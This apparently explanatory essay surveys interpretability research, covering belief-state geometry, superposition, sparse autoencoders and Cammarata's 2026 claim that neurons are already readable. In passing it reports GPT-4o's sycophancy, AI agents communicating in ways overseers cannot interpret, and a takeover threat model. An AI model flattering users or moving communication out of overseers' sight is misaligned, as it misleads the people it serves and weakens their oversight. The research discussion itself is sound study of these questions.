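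*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the best general reply to the view that AI minds are unknowable. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. If current methods can't explain neural networks, he thinks researchers should look for better ones.

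The argument about size also relies on too high a standard, since an explanation of one behaviour can be short even if an explanation of the whole model can't. Hinton's remark isn't conclusive either, because a solution can be easier to follow than to discover. The worry about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a short explanation of a model's usual behaviour gives little protection if the model does something harmful once in a million conversations.

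Someone who studies a system at a higher level is still explaining it by its parts. Meteorologists use pressure, temperature and wind, each of which summarises the motion of many molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that someone who asks how a car's differential works wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and strengthens or suppresses the pattern for a characteristic such as honesty. This method also involves looking inside the network. They object to trying to trace every step from neuron to neuron, which is compatible with people learning a good deal about AI minds.

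Potts concedes their practical point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in the fix. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests for now, but he would also invest in interpretability because he expects those tests to fail as the stakes rise.

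### A race between understanding and capability

Even if people can eventually understand AI minds, they may do so too late for the knowledge to be useful. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei credits Olah with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares engineers to gardeners, who choose the species, water, sunlight and trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

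He worries that interpretability will come too late. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it will provide an "MRI for AI" that reliably diagnoses problems in even very advanced models. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, that AI could arrive at least three years before the tools to diagnose it. One of his proposals, export controls on chips, might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use some of that time for interpretability. Closing the gap would also require faster research.

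Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei is optimistic because of recent progress, although he estimated that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts in one commercial model. It will be hard to tell whether the company has met the goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant known flaws and count how many a tool finds, but naturally occurring flaws may be harder to detect.

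Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in June 2026 that the opportunity to understand AI is shrinking. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they distinguish two ways people could stop understanding it. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, so that people see better results but understand less about what produces them. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate with one another in ways that drift from human language and reasoning, so that outsiders can't interpret their behaviour even though it is still coherent.

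Horvitz and West think people can catch risks early with only a partial understanding of AI, without accounting for every parameter. They want systems that help build AI to produce explanations people can examine. They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which would leave people ignorant of minds they could have understood.

### Whether capable AI had to be a mass of numbers

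If engineers could have built AI by hand, they chose not to know how it works. In the 2000s Yudkowsky hoped that a small team could work out the mathematics of a self-improving mind and prove that it would keep its original goals. His plan, like Melo and colleagues' advice to build from operations already proved safe, relied on designing the system from the start so that its properties could be proved.

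The history of AI is evidence against the simplest version of this plan. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems by encoding knowledge as definitions and rules, and researchers on the Cyc project spent decades writing down common sense in the same way. Systems that learned from data overtook these hand-written systems in vision and language. Even in chess, the strongest programs now use neural networks to judge positions, which makes them somewhat less legible than Deep Blue. A system that contained as much knowledge about the world as a language model would be enormous however engineers built it.

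But a large store of knowledge can still be legible, as an encyclopaedia is to someone who can read any page of it. Engineers might write a learning algorithm that discovers facts and stores them in a format people understand, with one entry for tyres and another for the colour black. A readable learning algorithm isn't enough, since gradient descent already is one. The learned content has to be readable too. A concept that a machine invents comes without a name, whether it is stored as a logical symbol or as a direction among neurons, so somebody would still have to find out what it means.

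Some researchers think networks could be built to be more legible. The statistician Bryon Aragam, in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, says engineers can "build the biggest, deepest neural network and still have interpretability baked in". Others would accept a system whose model of the world is unreadable as long as people could read and check its goals, which might be much simpler. The system would have to keep its goals separate from its knowledge, and ordinary training doesn't force a network to do this.

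Even when code is written by hand, readers can't always work out what it will do. For example, a short program can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and then repeat the process with the result. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. Engineers who wanted guarantees would have to avoid such processes as well as write readable code, and no one has shown that a system built under those limits could match a modern language model. The failure of expert systems shows that writing knowledge in by hand didn't work, but a more readable kind of learning might have.

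## The case that the training setup tells us what a network will represent

Engineers choose a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, so they know a good deal about it before training begins. Some researchers think using this knowledge is the best way to understand AI minds. In the strongest version of their view, someone who knows the training setup can derive much of what the trained network must represent, then check the derivation against its activations. In more modest versions, people can understand the setup even if they can't understand the weights, or can use it to predict how a network will behave.

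### A short recipe for a complicated result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a modest version of this case. An engineer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. But nobody can explain how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to its weights.

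They explain the difference by how far each thing can be compressed. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Much of what a capable system knows also consists of particular facts, such as that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle, so a network that has learned them must store them.

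This resembles Yampolskiy's premise that nothing much shorter than the complete model keeps all the relevant information, but Lillicrap and Kording draw a milder conclusion. They allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether engineers could use it to write a strong Go program without training one. They value the training setup because someone who knows the architecture, loss and learning rule can change them and build something new, whereas someone who has only the weights can do little except run the network on its original task. They don't claim that the setup reveals particular representations.

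The training recipe is short only if it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that a person could be told what is in every training image and still not grasp the whole. Llama 3.1 405B had about 37 tokens of training data for each weight, so the data, which supplies most of the content, is larger than the network.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious prediction. They expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training changes a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. They think the obstacle is the complexity of training, not a lack of access to it, since researchers can observe every step. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and simple laws that relate a large model's performance to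 its size and data.

They concede that present understanding is "primitive" and that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. The theory they hope for would mainly describe coarse averages, so it might never be enough to determine whether a particular model contains a particular feature. They expect mechanistic interpretability to supply those details, as biology does alongside physics.

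Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that AIs are "white boxes". Critics answered that having a network's weights isn't the same as understanding them. In a comment on *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Pope replied that the phrase refers to training by gradient descent and has almost nothing to do with interpretability. Gradient descent changes each weight directly, whereas a person who trains a dog can only reward or punish what the dog does.

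In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) counts the choice between "black box" and "white box" among his more "nitpicky" points. His main objection is that competition and coordination failures could lead to an AI takeover even if controlling an AI were technically easy. The white-box argument is therefore about how much control training gives people, and it does not settle how much the training setup reveals about what a network represents.

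### Predicting errors from the training task

Biologists often predict an animal's abilities from the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models, which are trained to predict text from the internet.

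GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 is one of the errors that "Embers of Autoregression" traces to training on text prediction. The paper predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the answer is rare, and would do better when the task is common online and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. This is because a text predictor does well by leaning towards likely words whenever it is uncertain, and the tendency remains when someone gives it a different task.

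A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It provides a clean test because the decoding procedure is the same whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence containing "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into a fluent one about not being ready for the apocalypse.

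McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. GPT-4 reversed a list of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found strong evidence for the effects they had predicted. This is a success for reasoning from the training setup, although such reasoning predicts only the direction of each effect, not its size.

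The analysis also covers only next-word prediction, and McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning for later work. Companies now also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct decoding however improbable the message is. Predicting current models' errors from their training requires taking that objective into account, and the 2023 percentages may no longer hold.

### Why a good predictor has to track what it can't see

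Researchers trying to derive what a network must represent, and not only how it will behave, have mostly used artificial data whose source they know completely. Suppose a machine tosses one of two coins out of sight and shows only the results. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.2. The first coin is equally likely to be A or B. After each toss, the machine keeps the coin with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. A network receives the results so far and has to predict the next one.

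Let b be the probability, given the results so far, that the next toss will use coin A. Researchers call b a belief, though it is only a number that anyone with the same information could calculate. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.7b.

If the toss lands heads, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it used coin A:

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.2(1 − b))

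With b = 0.5, this is 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. The machine may now switch coins, so the belief for the next toss is 0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.182, or 0.691. If the next toss lands tails, the calculation uses the chances of tails, 0.1 for coin A and 0.8 for coin B.

| Result | Belief in A before the toss | Belief that this toss used A | Belief in A for the next toss | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
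| heads | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.691 | 0.684 |
| tails | 0.691 | 0.218 | 0.331 | 0.432 |

Someone who knows the belief b can calculate the probability of any later sequence, and also knowing the past results wouldn't improve the calculation. Simpler summaries leave out useful information. If the same two results come in the opposite order, tails and then heads, the belief for the next toss is 0.572 instead of 0.331, so a network that only counted heads would predict badly.

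A perfect predictor also needs the belief, because different beliefs give different chances of heads. Nobody tells the network that there are two coins, and the loss measures only how well it predicts the next result. But any network that reaches the lowest possible loss must compute something from which an observer could recover the belief, b.

In this example the conclusion is nearly trivial, since the prediction itself reveals b. The argument is stronger when two different beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. A network that treated the two situations as the same would predict the next token equally well, but it would make worse predictions a few tokens later. So even training only on next-token prediction should favor a network that represents more than the next token requires.

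The same rule works for any number of hidden states. The belief becomes a list of probabilities, η, one for each state. After token x, the new belief is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one state, produces x and moves to another state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

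### The fractal that researchers predicted

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces a token, which is the state's most likely one 85% of the time.

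A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner means certainty about one state. Each new token maps the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and the next token does the same to the copies. After many tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. Shai and colleagues could calculate this pattern from the process alone, without training a network.

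They then trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the next token from up to ten earlier ones. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Shai and colleagues recorded this network's list of 64 activations, a, for every possible input and used linear regression to fit the formula b ≈ Wa + c, where b is the correct belief for that input and W and c are the same for all inputs. The fitted formula picked out a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations formed the predicted fractal when projected onto it.

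With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might produce the fractal even if the network didn't represent it, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, it put the other 80% in the right places. When they kept the fractal but matched its points to the wrong inputs, the regression placed everything near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, which shows that the architecture alone didn't produce it.

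Mess3 has the same weakness as the coins, because the next-token probabilities largely reveal the belief. A second process avoids this weakness. It produces two random bits, then their exclusive or, and then starts again. Someone who is sure the next bit is the first in a group of three and someone who is sure it is the second will both give 0 and 1 equal chances, but they will have different expectations about the bits that follow. An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs.

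The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between these beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For the distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. This is the best evidence that the network represented what the theory required and not just its next-token predictions. No single layer represented the full belief, and the researchers recovered it only when they combined the activations of every layer.

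The derivation shows that the network must contain the information, but not what form it will take. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So the theory doesn't imply that gradient descent will produce a linear representation, and this had to be discovered by experiment. Shai and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

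### How the architecture bends the geometry

Bayes' rule takes one token at a time, and each new belief depends on the last, but a transformer's attention collects information from all earlier positions at once and adds it together. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how this restriction affects the transformer's beliefs.

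Their equation starts from the belief someone would have with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. For the two coins, the starting belief is 0.5. Tails on the latest toss lowers it by 0.233. Heads on the toss before raises it by 0.115, less than the 0.191 it would have added as the latest toss, because the machine has since had another chance to switch coins. The total is about 0.38, but the correct belief is 0.33. The sum is wrong because how much one result should change the belief depends on the other results, and the equation calculates each correction separately.

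Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3. Immediately after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the equation but not the correct beliefs. The influence of earlier tokens also faded at the rate the equation gives, which in one version of Mess3 is a factor of 0.55 for each step back. The next part of the layer then turned this pattern into the correct one. The researchers noticed the odd fractal before they could explain it, so it is weaker evidence than the original result that the theory can predict what a network will represent. But the equation accounts for many measured quantities, and it describes a procedure as well as a representation.

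*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines more directly how much depends on the architecture. Its data come from a walker that moves at random across a grid, one square at a time, except that it must be at a set endpoint after 20 steps. Predicting the rest of a walk requires only the walker's position and the number of steps it has taken, not the order of its past moves.

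The researchers trained small transformers on the first eight moves of such walks. After attention, the activations consisted almost entirely of three quantities, x/t, y/t and log t, where x and y give the walker's position and t is the number of steps so far. If the walker goes right, right, up and left, it ends at (1, 1) after four steps, so x/t and y/t are both 0.25. The network assigns each of the four moves a direction, with opposite moves pointing opposite ways, and attention produces x/t and y/t by averaging the directions of the moves taken so far.

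These three quantities explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at that stage. Transformers that had learned walks with different endpoints or obstacles had very similar geometry there, and differed more in the later stage that converts position into a prediction. In one version, obstacles gave three squares the same options for the next move, but the transformers still represented those squares differently.

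The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a running summary. These predicted just as well, and linear probes could read position and time from their activations. But position and time were mixed in with other information and did not form a separate stage. The data and the objective determined what the networks needed to track, but the architecture affected how they arranged it, so this difference could not have been predicted from the data and the objective alone.

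### Why the months form a circle

Nobody knows the process that generates natural text, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs for it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* by measuring how often two words appear near each other. They wanted to explain why language models represent the twelve months roughly as a circle, in calendar order.

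The proof concerns word embedding models, which are much simpler than language models and give each word one fixed list of numbers. These models learn only from a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j)). Here P_ij is the probability that the two words appear close together, and P_i and P_j are the words' individual probabilities. The entry is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance. In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March have about the same entry as August and October.

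A smaller example with invented numbers shows how this produces a circle. Suppose the entry is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones.

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An embedding model takes its coordinates from the table's strongest eigenvectors, which are the patterns that change only in scale when the table multiplies them. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (3, 0, −3, 0), so this pattern has a strength of 3. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same strength, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has a strength of 1. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has a strength of 5, but its value is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. If we use the two patterns of strength 3 as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer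 at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle in the order of the year.

With twelve months, the strongest patterns are a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete one cycle a year and together trace a circle. Weaker, faster waves add ripples to it. Historical years don't repeat, so under the same mathematics they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. Such circles may also help a model with modular addition, such as working out which month comes five months after November.

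They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the data, and the circle remained. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and these associations are enough to put the months in order. A handful of strongly seasonal words restored the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. The geometry therefore comes from a regularity that involves the whole vocabulary.

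In October 2026, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extended the proof from shifts along a calendar or a line to a much wider range of symmetries. For example, musicians can transpose or invert a chord. If chord statistics stay the same under these changes, the mathematics predicts that chord embeddings will contain the circle of fifths.

### How far the derivations reach

Researchers can also derive some of the geometry of a network's representations from other training objectives. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, study networks that sort inputs, such as images of handwritten digits, into categories. They prove that an optimal network is most sensitive to small changes in the input where those changes most affect the probability of each category. In the simplest case, with two bell-shaped categories of equal width, this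 sensitivity (measured by Fisher information) is about 25 times as high where the categories are equally likely as where one of them is 99% likely. The network should therefore spread its representations apart near the boundary between categories, and it did so in experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits.

But an objective doesn't always force a network to represent the structure behind its data. Ratzon and Barak (*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, 2025) trained networks to take a position in a numbered row and a move, and give the new position. Each position had an arbitrary code, so the input didn't show that 5 was next to 6. A network could get every answer right by memorising the combinations of position and move, and when all the moves were short, its representations didn't line up in order. When the moves could cover a large part of the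 row, deep networks did arrange the positions in a line. Ratzon and Barak argue that gradient descent in deep networks is biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias favours an orderly line more strongly as the number of combinations to memorise grows.

This result is consistent with the belief argument, which concerns only which situations a network has to tell apart. Ratzon and Barak's networks always distinguished the positions, but whether the arrangement made sense to a person depended on the length of the moves and the depth of the network. Both are part of the setup, but nobody could have worked out their effect from what perfect prediction requires.

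The experiments on beliefs and grid walks also used small models and data that the researchers generated. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In theory, someone could describe all natural text as the output of a process with infinitely many hidden states, but no one can write that process down or calculate the beliefs it implies. Even for a realistic board game, a full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues leave open what the network would keep.

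Karkada and colleagues can study natural text and large models because they need only counts of words. But they started from words that people already knew to form a cycle, a line or a map. Their theory explains how a model will arrange the months once someone thinks to ask about them, but it doesn't list everything the model represents. It also gives each word a single position, whereas a language model's representation of a word changes with context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle of months becomes rounder from one layer to the next. Karkada and colleagues observed this inside the model but don't yet have a theory that explains it.

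## The case that a trained network can be read directly

Researchers could derive the circle of months because they already knew that months form a cycle. To find out what else a model represents, they have to examine the trained network itself. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others proposed a programme for doing this in *Zoom In*, based on three claims they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, so work on one helps with the next.

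Their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs. One of its neurons responds to cars, and its strongest connections come from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. A window near the top of the area the car neuron covers raises its activation, and a window near the bottom lowers it. Wheels have the opposite effect. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can therefore read the weights as a description of a car, with windows above and wheels below.

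Cammarata, Olah and others later worked out how a family of neurons in the same network detects curves. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This replacement passes the kind of test that Lillicrap and Kording proposed for a language that describes networks, though on a far smaller task than playing Go.

But another InceptionV1 neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several apparently unrelated things, researchers can't interpret its weights this way. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later one could mean that the later neuron detects cats, cars, or both. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

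### How a network could store more features than it has neurons

Olah and his colleagues saw a possible cause in the layer after the car neuron, where the network seemed to spread its car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that it was a way to save space, since a car and a dog rarely appear in the same part of a photograph.

Suppose a network needs to store three features, A, B and C, in a layer with only two neurons. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, which are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. It then applies the same cut-off at zero as the tiny network, max(0, z).

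| Active features | The two activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the cut-off removes the interference and the reading is exactly right. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be. When all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

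Sharing neurons works well if the features are rare. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only about 0.03% of the time, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. If A and B each had their own neuron and C were left out, the network would miss C 1% of the time, for an average error of 0.01, which is 66 times as large. But if each feature were active half of the time, sharing would be slightly worse than leaving out C, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. Most of the things a language model needs to represent are rare, since very few sentences concern any particular bridge or chemical.

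Networks could pack features more tightly, but the features would then be easier to confuse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, the pair might be confused with "apple".

Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. In the example with three features, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it depends on all three. Features that share a neuron can be unrelated, as long as they rarely occur together. If real networks work this way, researchers will learn little from studying neurons one at a time and will first have to find the directions that represent features.

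### Separating the features with a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find those directions. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, which gives a list of numbers, a, for each token. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer list of feature strengths:

f = max(0, Ea + c)

It then tries to rebuild the original activations from a dictionary D, which contains one direction for each feature. It multiplies every direction by its feature's strength and adds them up:

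â = Df + d

Training adjusts E, c, D and d to make this loss as small as possible:

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that the autoencoder reconstructs each list of activations from only a few features. The researchers choose the number of features, m, and λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. After training, a person or another AI model names each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

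The penalty helps to separate overlapping features, but it can also combine features that the network stores separately. In the example with two neurons, A and B together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three original directions can rebuild these exactly with strengths of 1, 1 and 0, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only one strength of 1, at a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, training will therefore favour an entry for the combination. The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the researchers' choices.

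In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In May 2024 the company applied it to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. These results showed that the method worked on a large model and that the feature could affect the model's output.

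It was also clearly incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

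### The evidence against the dictionaries

Later experiments raised doubts about the features autoencoders found. Researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the resulting features got about the same standard automated interpretability scores as features from trained models. This may be because text has a sparse structure of its own, which even a random network preserves, so an autoencoder could find a feature for a word simply because the word is in the input. Some features from the trained models clearly did reflect something the model had learned, but the usual scores didn't distinguish them from the rest.

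Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, with different random starting values. Only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 also appeared in the others. If the autoencoders were listing features already present in the network, their dictionaries should have agreed much more. The features can still be meaningful, because there can be several useful ways to divide up the same activations, but the disagreement means that no single dictionary is the definitive list of the network's features.

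The names researchers gave features could also mislead. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. The same post reports that features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that a plain linear probe detected harmful requests better than a probe that used an autoencoder's features, and made autoencoders a lower priority. However, training a probe requires examples of the property it should detect. Autoencoders appealed partly because they might reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, and these comparisons didn't test that.

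Potts defends interpretability as a field but ridiculed this branch of it in a satirical verse, *Methodological disaster zone*. In it, he likens sparse autoencoders to much older statistical techniques and predicts that causal methods will win. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah himself as saying that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

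### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea of superposition, argues that the idea was a mistake. He claims that researchers can read most neurons as they are, without a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it has not gone through peer review.

His employer, Goodfire, sells products and partnerships based on interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been in talks to buy Goodfire or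 work with it. These interests are a reason to give extra weight to tests by people outside the company, though they don't count against the evidence itself.

Cammarata's first example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. When he looked again at the images that activated it, he saw that a cat's face and the front of a car both contain a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V shape is the better explanation, because nobody would expect a cat-or-car detector to respond to flames or pool tables. It may not be the full explanation, though. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings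 Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share.

Cammarata's argument about the car and dog neurons is stronger. If a network stores a car feature across dog neurons to save space, some later neuron has to recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says that it was the only circuit of this kind he saw, and that he knows of no other published example. The lack of a second example could just mean that few people have looked, but without a neuron that recovers the car feature, the first example isn't evidence of storage.

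He also argues that InceptionV1's architecture explains why researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the network with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Superposition and Cammarata's account predict different things about small networks. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, a small network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones had broader meanings instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is some of his best evidence, but it comes from image models and depends on his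 judgement of what counts as one broad meaning.

Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still seem to have several meanings result from a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. In another model, he found a neuron that fired for "pr", for some Bengali text and for encoded web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too.

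But even if every neuron had one meaning, features could still overlap elsewhere in the network. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a residual stream that is only 1,600 numbers wide. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another there, so the rest have to overlap, as A, B and C do in two dimensions. Cammarata's evidence is about whether neurons are readable, so it doesn't count against this kind of superposition.

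If neurons are readable, though, they could do what researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to do. A model has many more neurons than its residual stream has numbers, and few neurons are strongly active at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with an autoencoder's features. Neurons are also part of the model, so a dictionary made of them would be the same every time.

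### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. Each neuron in a model like Qwen computes two sums from its input, a gate and a second number. It passes the gate through a function that brings negative values close to zero, then multiplies the result by the second number. With a gate of 4 and a second number of 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the second number is −2, the activation is about −7.9. With a gate of −4 and a second number of 2, it is only about −0.1. The neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different texts may produce each.

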